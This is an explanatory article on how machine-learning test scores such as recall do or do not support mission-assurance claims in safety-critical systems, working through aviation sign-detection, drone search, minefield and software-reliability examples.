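# From Laboratory Test Scores to Mission Assurance for Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Use

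## What mission assurance asks and what a test score says

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people, damage property or harm the environment. Examples include flight controls, radiation therapy machines, railway signals and missile guidance. Engineers have a good record with such systems. The U.S. National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would, on average, fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

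Developers now want to use machine learning in these systems, mostly to interpret what sensors pick up, such as a pedestrian in a camera image or a tumour in a scan. A learned model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In supervised learning, people label a set of examples, the training data, by marking, for instance, whether each image contains a pedestrian. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the model's outputs match the labels as closely as it can. Developers hold back other labelled examples, the test data, and run the finished model on them. The test score measures how often its outputs are correct. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of objects or events present that the model detects.

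The people who depend on a system need mission assurance, which is justified confidence that the system will complete the user's mission within the losses the user has declared tolerable. The user is the operator or organisation that relies on the system, and it sets the mission, the unacceptable losses and the tolerable rates. Siil (2021), in *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, uses the phrase in much the same sense, to mean that a vehicle should behave safely and also achieve its operational goals, in foreseen and unforeseen circumstances. Siil's example is an imaginary self-piloting submarine for tourists. Such a submarine would be perfectly safe if it never left the dock, but it would fail its mission. Siil observes that many methods examine the safety and security of a system, but only a handful consider the operator's requirements or mission.

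On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, researchers regard a 5% error rate as excellent, while critical subsystems may have to achieve failure rates below one in a billion. The National Academies committee considers that gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The comparison is rough, because the 5% is the share of photographs labelled wrongly, while a failure rate is the number of failures of a whole function, normally per hour of operation. A wrong label need not cause a failure, so someone has to work out how the error rate translates into a failure rate.

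### One detector, two users

Safety risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context. The National Academies committee notes that the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in military service. A safety objective expresses tolerable risk as the highest accepted rate of a harmful event per hour, flight or mission.

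Suppose a detector marks small man-made objects on the ground in drone images with a recall of 95% on each pass, and its misses are independent. A search team looking for a lost hiker's rucksack can fly over the area as often as it likes, and the chance that three passes all miss the rucksack is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. A mine-clearance team flies the same detector once along a lane that holds 20 mines, and then people walk down the lane. The chance that the detector finds all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that it misses at least one.

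These last figures are probabilities of failure on demand. A probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on one occasion when the user needs it. An occasion is a whole search for the search team and a whole lane for the clearance team. The two teams' probabilities differ by a factor of about 5,000, even though the recall is the same.

The search team's figure depends heavily on the passes being independent. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, points out that a model which has stopped learning is deterministic, so it always gives the same response to an identical input, whether right or wrong. Three flights along the same line, at the same height and in the same light, may therefore find little more than one flight would. If three rucksacks in every hundred lie where the detector misses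 them from every angle, no number of passes will raise the team's success rate above 97%.

Recall also leaves out false alarms, which send the search team on a detour and make the clearance team do a careful excavation. Nor does it account for what a team would do without the detector. *Panel Summaries and Notes* (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues), a record of a 2019 workshop on autonomous systems, remarks that deciding not to field such a system has safety consequences too. A search team whose only other option is a tired volunteer with binoculars might sensibly accept a much worse detector.

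### Four inferences from a score to a mission

Testers have always had to draw conclusions beyond what they tested. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report for the American defence department's test community, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) write that a tester must identify the tasks, measurable outcomes, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and test points that allow inferences across those conditions. They warn that testers cannot infer how a black-box system, one whose decision process nobody can see, will behave in untested scenarios. Getting from a learned model's test score to a claim about its mission takes four such inferences, and any one of them can fail even if the others hold.

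A test set is only a sample, so the first step is to estimate how the model performs on all similar data. A detector that finds 95 of 100 test objects has a measured recall of 95%, but its recall on all similar data could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%. If it finds 950 of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 93.5% to 96%. Learning theory also provides bounds on the error over unseen data, but the National Academies committee cautions that these depend on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

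Then comes the step from those data to the user's operational profile, meaning how often each condition occurs in that user's missions. Pai defines a model's probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which it is wrong:

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)

Here x runs over the possible inputs, e(x) is 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right, and P(x) is how often x occurs. The model determines e(x), and the user's missions determine P(x). Suppose the drone detector finds 97% of objects in daylight and 77% at dusk. A test set with nine daylight objects for every dusk object gives the familiar 95%. If four-fifths of the objects a search team needs to find appear at dusk, the same model finds 81%. This difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. The National Academies committee describes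 a common case in medicine, where developers train an imaging system on data from a university hospital's patients, and another hospital with many veterans or rural patients then uses it.

Mission assurance also requires working out how single outputs lead to mission outcomes. Pai works through an aircraft emergency braking system in which a neural network detects No Entry signs in camera images as the aircraft taxis. Other software counts the detections in a run of twelve images and confirms a sign if the count reaches a threshold, regardless of their order. The network can therefore miss the sign in several images without harm, but if the count falls short of the threshold, the crew gets no warning. The pilots are also supposed to look for the signs themselves, and the system is a backup for when they are distracted. To estimate the probability of an aircraft ending up in the wrong place,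 an analyst needs to know the counting rule, how much misses tend to cluster in similar images, and something about how the crew behaves.

The remaining inference is from the version tested to the version in service. Retraining produces a different function, and a new camera or a change to the software that prepares images for the network can in effect do the same. The National Academies committee wants systems in changing environments to collect novel cases and retrain on them, but after each retraining the old test score describes a model that is no longer in use. Operating conditions can also change while the model stays the same, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for monitoring in service to check that design assumptions remain valid.

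Each kind of evidence about a learned system supports one or more of these inferences. Larger random samples strengthen the inference to all similar data, and a proof can replace sampling for the inputs it covers. Experiments that alter the inputs, and calculations that reweight results by condition, support the inference to the user's profile. Simulations, flight trials and operational tests (tests of the whole system with typical users under realistic mission conditions) mainly support the inference to mission outcomes. Field records can support all four inferences, including the one about the version in service, but they become available after the user has accepted the risk. Reviews of test practice help show whether the testers' results deserve the trust placed in them.

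System design can also reduce how much the evidence has to show about the learned component. In run-time assurance, a simpler, trusted monitor can take over from that component during operation. *GURU* (2026) describes the underlying pattern, the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches control to a verified fallback when the system approaches the edge of its safe envelope. A wrong output then need not cause the mission to fail, provided the monitor detects the problem in time.

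### Three kinds of surprise

Designers foresee some conditions but sample them rarely. They know that snow can cover a stop sign, for example, but the training set may hold few pictures of one in that state. Training tends to make the problem worse because the algorithm minimises average error, which can mean performing worse on rare cases to perform better on common ones. Because they know the condition, engineers can collect more examples of it and report its results separately, so that the average does not hide them.

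Other surprises occur when a system is used outside its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. A driver-assistance system built for motorways in daylight and good weather may encounter fog. It should detect the fog and not operate. But the component that checks for fog may itself be a learned vision model, and the National Academies committee observes that such a check will also make errors.

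The hardest surprises are unanticipated stimuli, which are inputs or situations that neither the designers nor the testers provided for. They can occur well inside the design domain, such as a new type of vehicle on a sunny motorway or a new disease in an ordinary clinic. Engineers try to catch them with novelty detectors, which compare a new object with the model's internal representation of known ones. But a network learns only the features its training task requires, so the detector can miss an object that is new in some other respect. Novelty detectors are also hard to evaluate, because engineers usually want to train on any novel input they collect, after which it is no longer novel. They can hold some back for testing, but the resulting error rate is valid only if known novelties are representative of future ones. The National Academies committee concludes that nobody can check this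 assumption before deployment.

The boundaries between these cases depend on what people foresaw, so an image alone cannot settle them. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao et al., 2017) describes a crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white, high-riding trailer against a bright sky. The designers had presumably thought of white trailers and of bright skies, but only their records could show whether they had thought of the two together.

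### Tracing and covering the code

For conventional software, engineers rely on more than a test score. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, requires traceability, which *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes as linking every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. The standard also requires structural coverage, because code that the tests never reach may do something no requirement calls for. Depending on how critical the software is, the tests must together execute every statement, take every branch both ways, or show that each condition inside a branch can change the outcome by itself.

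Neither method works well on a neural network. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain why in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. The network's function is determined by weights that an algorithm set, and nobody can identify which weights implement a particular requirement. The surrounding code is simple arithmetic with hardly any branches, so almost any input runs all of it. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input achieved 100% code coverage on most of the systems they tested but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. Tests can therefore achieve full code coverage even when the network gets nearly everything wrong.

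*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes part of the problem to a lack of determinism. It quotes a European aviation study that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic", and adds that a trained network breaks the rule that the same input produces the same output. The point about the link seems right, but a network with fixed weights does not break that rule. A tester can run it twice on one image and get the same result. The tester lacks a requirement that defines the right answer for every input in advance. The closest substitute is the training data, which the National Academies committee treats as the component's specification, though one that will always be incomplete.

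Dmitriev and colleagues find a way to satisfy DO-178C at Level D, the lowest level for software whose failure still has some safety effect. They treat the trained network as a detailed design and hand it to programmers to implement. Objectives for requirements at that degree of detail do not apply at Level D, so the assessment does not have to address the tracing problem. That may be reasonable for a minor function, but it does not show how a critical one could meet the standard. According to *GURU*, the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint standard for learned components.

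Researchers have also tried measuring how many neurons a set of tests activates, much as software testers measure how many lines of code their tests run. A tool built by Pei and colleagues used this measure, called neuron coverage, and found thousands of errors, including a driving network that steered into a guardrail when the image became slightly darker. But the tool also searched for inputs on which several networks disagreed, and Pei and colleagues doubted that high neuron coverage alone would expose many errors. Later results support that doubt. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports a weak correlation between coverage and robustness. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading measure based on the spread of neuron outputs. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a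 variance of 100. Adding two more at +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so more testing yields less coverage. The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in the experiments of Kim and colleagues.

Coverage is no better an indicator of errors in language models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, compared inputs that cause errors with inputs that merely contain noise, and found that the error-causing inputs produced only 0.32% more coverage. Coverage did track the diversity of the test inputs in most of their configurations, so it can help a tester notice that a test set is narrow, but it is not evidence that the model is right.

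### Claim, evidence and argument

Engineers who cannot trace a function through its code must justify it in another way, usually with a claim, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false and that specifies the use and conditions it covers. Evidence is a recorded result, such as a test score, a proof or a flight log. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including every assumption it depends on. An assurance case is a written argument that uses evidence to support the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes reusable patterns for the parts of an assurance case that concern data, training and testing.

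The search team might claim that three daylight passes from different directions will miss no more than one rucksack in a thousand. The evidence is that the detector found 950 of 1,000 test objects. In its argument, the team must explain why those objects resemble rucksacks in its terrain, why misses on different passes are close to independent, and why the detector on the drone today is the one the testers ran. If the team starts to fly at dusk, the evidence is still true, but the argument no longer applies to its missions.

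## Deriving the model's requirement from the user's tolerable loss

Somebody had to choose the figure of one rucksack in a thousand in the search team's claim. Engineers usually arrive at such numbers through hazard analysis. They list the losses the user will not accept, identify the system states that could lead to those losses (the hazards), and set a safety objective for each hazard. They then translate these objectives into requirements for individual parts, including the learned model.

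Civil aviation has a settled method for choosing the objectives based on the severity of each hazard. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), written for makers of large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration sorts hazards into classes by their effects and gives each class an allowable average probability per flight hour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowable rate per flight hour |
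|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, passengers in distress and possibly injured | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA does not require a numerical analysis for minor hazards. It considers a numerical analysis alone generally insufficient for catastrophic hazards, because the inputs are too uncertain.

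### Dividing the allowance among the parts

Engineers have to divide the failure rate allowed for a whole function among the parts that could cause it to fail. They often do this with a fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath. If any one of several rare failures is enough to cause the hazard, their probabilities roughly add, so each part gets a share of the total. If several failures must happen together, their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent.

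Pai applies this method to the taxiing aircraft described earlier, whose network detects No Entry signs. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which warns crews who are about to enter a prohibited taxiway or stray onto a road. Because the system is only a backup, a missing warning counts as a minor hazard, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai leaves out the system's automatic braking function. An operator who relied on automatic braking might well face a more severe hazard, and the same network would then have to meet a stricter target.

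In Pai's fault tree, the warning can go wrong because of the cockpit warning system, the controller that decides when to warn, a random hardware fault, or the learned component. The tree leaves out errors in ordinary software, which aviation engineers handle by requiring a more rigorous development process for more critical software. They reserve failure probabilities for hardware. Pai departs from this practice by also giving the learned component a failure probability, which depends on how often it encounters images that it gets wrong. Pai also corrects the earlier assessment, which treated a missing warning as equivalent to losing the warning function, even though a warning can fail to appear while all the equipment is working.

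The earlier assessment allotted 4×10⁻⁴ per flight to the learned component missing a sign. For an average flight of four hours, that is a tenth of what the safety objective allows the whole function. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2×10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000. Pai states this limit both per flight and per taxi operation, but after the halving it makes most sense per sign, as a probability of failure on demand with each sign counting as one demand.

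### From one sign to twelve images

The component bases its decision on a run of twelve images, and the distance needed to stop the aircraft limits how long those images can take. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second, and the system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres under maximum braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, so the component needs roughly ten images per second to get all twelve in time.

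The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Pai assumes that the network misses each image with the same probability p, and that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next any more likely. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

P(component fails) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

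C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images the network misses. The formula gives 2×10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, the highest tolerable miss rate per image. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that rate, the formula gives a failure on about one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the allowance. A miss rate of 0.1 is a recall of 90%, so the derivation converts a limit on warnings that fail to appear into an ordinary test score.

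The required score depends on the counting rule as well as on the safety objective. Pai reads off a graph that the tolerable miss rate would be about 0.177 if five detections were enough to confirm a sign, and about 0.087 if seven were needed. Developers who struggle to train a better network could therefore be tempted to relax the rule. Dmitriev and colleagues, using a different distribution, chose a threshold of five and a miss rate of up to 0.19.

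Pai also works out how many images testers need to estimate the miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average over n independent samples differs from the true average by more than a tolerance ε. To keep that chance below δ, the testers need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai takes ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, which requires 26,393 test images. If the network's miss rate on them is at most 0.1, the testers can be very confident that its true miss rate is below 0.112. Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of errors, and Pai suggests that other methods would need fewer images. The usual normal approximation, for instance, needs about 6,800 for the same tolerance and confidence.

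### When the network misses the same sign every time

A recall of 90% is a surprisingly easy target for a safety function. It is sufficient under the formula because seven independent misses in twelve images are very unlikely even when individual misses are fairly common. For the same reason, a stricter safety objective barely changes the requirement. If a missing warning were catastrophic, the objective would be a million times stricter. If the learned component kept the same share of that objective, a network that misses 1.6% of images would still meet the requirement.

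This result is hard to believe because the twelve images, taken within little more than a second, are as alike as the drone's repeated passes along one line. If the paint has faded or the sun is behind the sign, the network will probably miss the sign in most of them. The FAA tells analysts to consider multiple failures that have a common cause, and one faded sign can cause up to twelve misses.

In the extreme case, the network misses one sign in ten in every image of that sign and never misses the others. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, so it meets Pai's requirement. But the component fails on one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit of 2×10⁻⁴. Much weaker clustering still puts the component well over the limit. Suppose one sign in a hundred is hard to see, and the network misses these signs in half their images and the other signs in 9.6% of theirs. The average miss rate is still 0.1,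 but the component now fails on about 0.4% of signs, about 20 times the limit.

A test on 26,393 images would not reveal the flaw in either network, because it measures only the average miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the images to be independent. If the testers used all twelve images from each approach to a sign, they would reach that total after about 2,200 approaches, but they would have far less information than 26,393 independent images would provide.

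Clustering can also make a network better than its score suggests. Suppose a network misses every sign in the first six images, when the sign is still small, and detects it in the last six. Its miss rate is 50%, five times what Pai allows, but the component still confirms every sign. So a good score per image is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result per sign.

Another of Pai's requirements comes closer to addressing the problem. It limits the proportion of misses in a run of twelve images to 0.187, which Pai obtains by adding one standard deviation to the expected number of misses. A limit on each run would catch the network that misses every image of a tenth of signs. But three misses in twelve exceed the limit, and a network with a miss rate of 0.1 and independent misses would have three or more in about 11% of runs. The limit would therefore reject the network that Pai's formula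 describes about as often as it rejects the dangerous one.

Pai accepts that the images are correlated and that the component's real behaviour violates the independence assumption, but replies that the binomial model is for specifying requirements, not verifying them. Engineers choose the numbers as if misses were independent, and testers then check the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences. Pai adds that random misses lie between the best systematic behaviour, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. On this view, any component shown in testing to meet the requirements will also meet the safety objective.

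That last step holds only because the first requirement on the list is the objective itself, a probability below 2×10⁻⁴ of failing to confirm a sign. Pai wants testers to verify every requirement, and a component that meets the first is good enough whatever its misses look like. Meeting the requirements for single images does not guarantee meeting the first one, as the example of the network with the impossible tenth of signs shows. The single-image requirements give developers a training target and a quick way to compare versions, but testers still have to check the sign-level requirement directly.

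To test the limit directly, testers record many separate approaches to different signs in varied light and weather, run the whole component on each sequence, and count how often it fails to confirm the sign. They would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure to be 95% confident that the component meets the limit. Collecting 26,393 independent images would take more approaches, because each image would have to come from a different one. Approaches can also be correlated. A thousand recordings of the same four signs at one airport would repeat the original mistake of treating correlated data as independent, only on a larger scale.

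### False alarms

These calculations cover only signs that are actually present. Pai assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign and leaves false detections for later work, but concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without them. The fault tree includes a false warning as one way the system can malfunction, but without a number of its own.

The omission matters because the counting rule affects both kinds of error. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in one image in twenty, again independently. An aircraft that records ten images per second during a ten-minute taxi produces 500 separate runs of twelve images. A threshold of six detections would produce a false warning in about one taxi operation in 180. A threshold of five, which makes the limit on misses easier to meet, would produce one in about one operation in 11. Crews might soon learn to ignore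 a warning that is so often wrong.

The harm from a false warning depends on the phase of flight. During taxiing, it causes an unnecessary stop. During take-off, a false warning from a similar system could lead the crew to brake from high speed, risking brake fires and burst tyres. The user therefore has to state a second tolerable rate, for false warnings, and the designers have to find a threshold and a network that satisfy both rates.

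### Missions with several measures

Some users cannot reduce their mission to one hazard and one rate. *Trusted AI SE*, a 2025 presentation by Cornejo, Salado and colleagues to the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), models a battalion that must cross a minefield. A drone surveys the ground and predicts where the mines are, and a human expert watches the drone's video and makes separate predictions. A ground rover clears the mines, and the soldiers go where the operator directs them.

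Systems engineers judge such a mission by measures of effectiveness, which describe how well the mission goes rather than how well a component performs. Cornejo and colleagues define three. The first is the time needed to declare a path clear. The second, which they call effectiveness, is the likelihood that a path declared clear is clear. The third is trustworthiness, the degree to which the soldiers believe that the path is safe. Each measure has a threshold, but they leave its value as a placeholder.

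It makes sense to measure the soldiers' trust separately from the state of the path. Soldiers who distrust a clear path may refuse to cross it, and the mission fails even though every prediction was right. If they trust a path that still contains mines, they walk into the mines. An average of the two measures could hide either outcome. Higher recall does not necessarily produce more trust, since the soldiers cannot observe recall and are more likely to judge by whether the rover is moving ahead of them.

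A derivation like Pai's is possible for effectiveness alone, and it produces a much stricter requirement. Suppose the commander wants a 99% chance that the detector finds all 20 mines in the earlier lane. If misses are independent, the detector must find each mine with a probability of 0.99 to the power of 1/20, or about 99.95%. It may therefore miss only about one mine in 2,000, whereas the sign detector may miss one image in ten. The requirement is stricter because the mine detector must find all 20 mines with one look at each, while the sign detector gets twelve looks at a single sign.

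Clustering has the opposite effect in the minefield. If the detector's misses are concentrated in a few difficult lanes, a larger share of the other lanes will be completely clear. For a given recall, assuming independence therefore makes the mine detector look worse than it is, whereas it makes the sign detector look better. An analyst has to know how the mission combines the outputs before calling the assumption cautious.

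Time, clearance and trust together are too complicated for such a formula, so Cornejo and colleagues use simulation. Each scenario combines a system design with a way of carrying out the mission. The soldiers might wait until the rover has finished, walk alongside it or follow some distance behind. An enemy may distort messages or cut communication links. They plan to run each scenario 100 times with random variation. That is enough to distinguish designs whose results differ widely, but if one crossing in a thousand ends in an explosion, 100 runs have about a 90% chance of including no explosions.

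The simulation also has to represent common causes of error. The expert watches the same video that the drone's model interprets, so leaves that hide a mine from one will often hide it from the other. If the simulation drew their errors independently, it would overstate the benefit of the expert. Cornejo and colleagues recommend separating the prediction from the decision to act on it, and accounting for uncertainty in the decision. The system could then send the rover to check a doubtful spot without first labeling it mined or clear.

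### Starting from losses instead of failures

Fault trees model losses as combinations of failures, but some losses occur without any failure. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software allowed the brakes and reverse thrust to operate only when it registered that the aircraft was on the ground, but the wheels were skimming over the water with too little weight on them to meet that condition. According to Thomas (2018), the wheel brakes stayed off for four seconds and the reverse thrust for nine, although the software was working as designed. Two people died, and Airbus later lowered the required weight from 6.3 tons to 2 tons. Even if the engineers had measured every component's failure rate perfectly, they could not have predicted the accident from those rates, because the mistake was in the requirement.

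Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, is a method for finding such problems. The analyst begins by listing the losses, which can include a failed mission. *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of teaching slides on the method, lists mission loss alongside deaths, property damage and pollution. The analyst then identifies hazards that could lead to the losses and draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person or software, acts on a process and receives feedback about it.

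Next, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. The controller might fail to take the action when it is needed, or take it when it would cause harm. It might also act too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long. Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios that explain how each of these could happen, for example because the controller's model of the process is wrong, and proposes ways to prevent them.

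On the taxiing aircraft, the warning to the crew is a control action. Pai quantifies the case of a missing warning. An analyst who follows the steps is unlikely to leave out the false warning, because the question about harmful actions leads directly to it. The question about timing reveals that the sixth detection may arrive only in the last of the twelve images, when the pilot has no time to spare. The pilots are controllers too. If they come to rely on the warning and stop looking for signs, the system is no longer a backup. The argument for calling a missing warning a minor hazard then fails, and the derivation of 2×10⁻⁴ starts from that classification.

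There is some evidence that STPA finds hazards that standard methods miss. An MIT report reworked the wheel-brake example from ARP 4761, the aviation industry's guide to safety assessment. A post in the mailing-list thread *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* quotes the report's conclusion that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Ladkin (2014), replying in the same thread, agreed that engineers have to improve on the traditional methods but was wary of generalising from the comparison.

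*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a later exercise on real systems. Specialists from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the International Civil Aviation Organization learned STPA and applied it to systems that other teams had already assessed in the standard way. The organisers then compared both sets of results with safety problems that had emerged in operation and that neither group had known about. The specialists had found real flaws that the earlier teams overlooked.

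This is better evidence than a textbook example, but it has limits. Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook, and the findings come largely from surveys of the participants, who included only about 20 people from the FAA. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the case studies were small and that nobody applied the method to a full certification project. They add that a team normally needs an experienced facilitator, and that learning this role typically takes years of leading large projects. An operator who relies on the handbook alone will probably get weaker results.

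The Aerospace Corporation, which supports American space programmes, has tried STPA on systems with learned components. In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analyse a tool that reads managers' weekly reports. One language model picks out passages with a negative tone as possible risks. Another compares these passages across customers, and people review those that are at least 65% similar, in case several customers face the same problem. The losses they list include unmet customer needs, exposed customer data, and failure to identify a valid risk.

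Several of the resulting hazards are unrelated to the models' accuracy. The first listed is that managers do not record bad news in their reports. Even a language model with perfect recall cannot find a risk that nobody wrote down, so the remedy is to give managers guidance. Crombie and Byrne count 69 loss scenarios that involve an unsafe control action and 86 that do not, and they propose more than 100 mitigations, many of which concern staffing, design reviews and the monitoring of input data. They also began to analyse a second system, a network that detects faint objects in infrared images of space, and concluded that STPA is useful while engineers can still change the design.

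Two of the hazards in the first analysis do lead to requirements on the models' scores. For too many false positives, Crombie and Byrne require the developers to tune the tone model to a set false-positive rate. For too many false negatives, they specify the true negative rate. This looks like a slip, because the true negative rate is the share of harmless passages that the model correctly leaves unflagged, so it also measures false alarms. The true positive rate, or recall, falls when the model overlooks risks, and they do specify it for a neighbouring hazard. A developer who tuned the model to the true negative rate could meet the requirement and still have too many false negatives.

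STPA identifies which rates need a limit but does not calculate the limits. To set the false-positive limit for the report-reading tool, somebody has to find out how many false alarms the reviewers can read each week before they start to skim. To set the limit for overlooked risks, somebody has to decide how many the company could bear to miss. An analyst can then use a fault tree or a simulation to derive the models' limits from those figures, as long as they also check whether the models' errors tend to occur together.

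## How much testing a reliability claim needs

To check a limit such as the sign detector's 2×10⁻⁴, testers can run the component many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence choose n so that a component right at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

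(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For the sign detector, the rule gives the earlier figure of 15,000 approaches without a failure. Ten aircraft that each fly five times a day and approach two signs per flight would make that many approaches in about five months.

The 95% means that a component too unreliable to meet the limit would pass such a test at most one time in 20. The chance that a component that passed meets the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable the component was likely to be before the test.

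A test that allows no failures also rejects many good components. A sign detector with half the permitted failure probability has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure probability would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit. Testers can instead allow a few failures in a longer test. If they allow one failure, they need about 4.74/p trials, or 23,700 approaches, and if they allow two, they need about 31,500.

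Developers have to choose the test plan before they start. Suppose they aim for 15,000 failure-free approaches, see one failure, and then decide to continue to 23,700. A component exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Developers will also want to repair the fault and restart the count from zero. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite an earlier finding that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing.

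### One failure in a billion hours

For a catastrophic hazard in a large aircraft, the limit is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The same rule then requires three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

The limit is not excessively strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that meets the limit still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

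Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same impasse in the same year. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

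Butler and Finelli then consider whether reliability growth models could avoid the problem by extrapolating from the failures that programmers have already found and fixed. In an experiment on one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. Those that remain cause failures so rarely that finding them takes longer and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

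Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check it in 1.3 years. For the sign detector, testers would still have to record 15,000 different approaches and establish whether each contained a sign. A computer can replay a recorded approach in moments, but replaying the same one adds no information.

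Engineers can also build several versions of a program and have them vote on the output. If three versions run once a second, each fails on one execution in a million, and their failures are independent, the chance that two fail together is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the voting system's failure probability could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. Testing cannot establish independence at this level, because two versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably show no joint failure in a century of testing.

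The experiments so far are discouraging. Butler and Finelli describe one in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this can happen even when the programmers never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, if one neural network misclassifies a faded sign, a second network is more likely to misclassify it too.

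Littlewood and Strigini also work out what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds on another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must have more or less believed, before the test, that the system would last that long.

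Both papers therefore conclude that testing alone cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini still consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat every other risk numerically. Butler and Finelli see a choice between relaxing the requirement and giving up on measuring it, and like neither option. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

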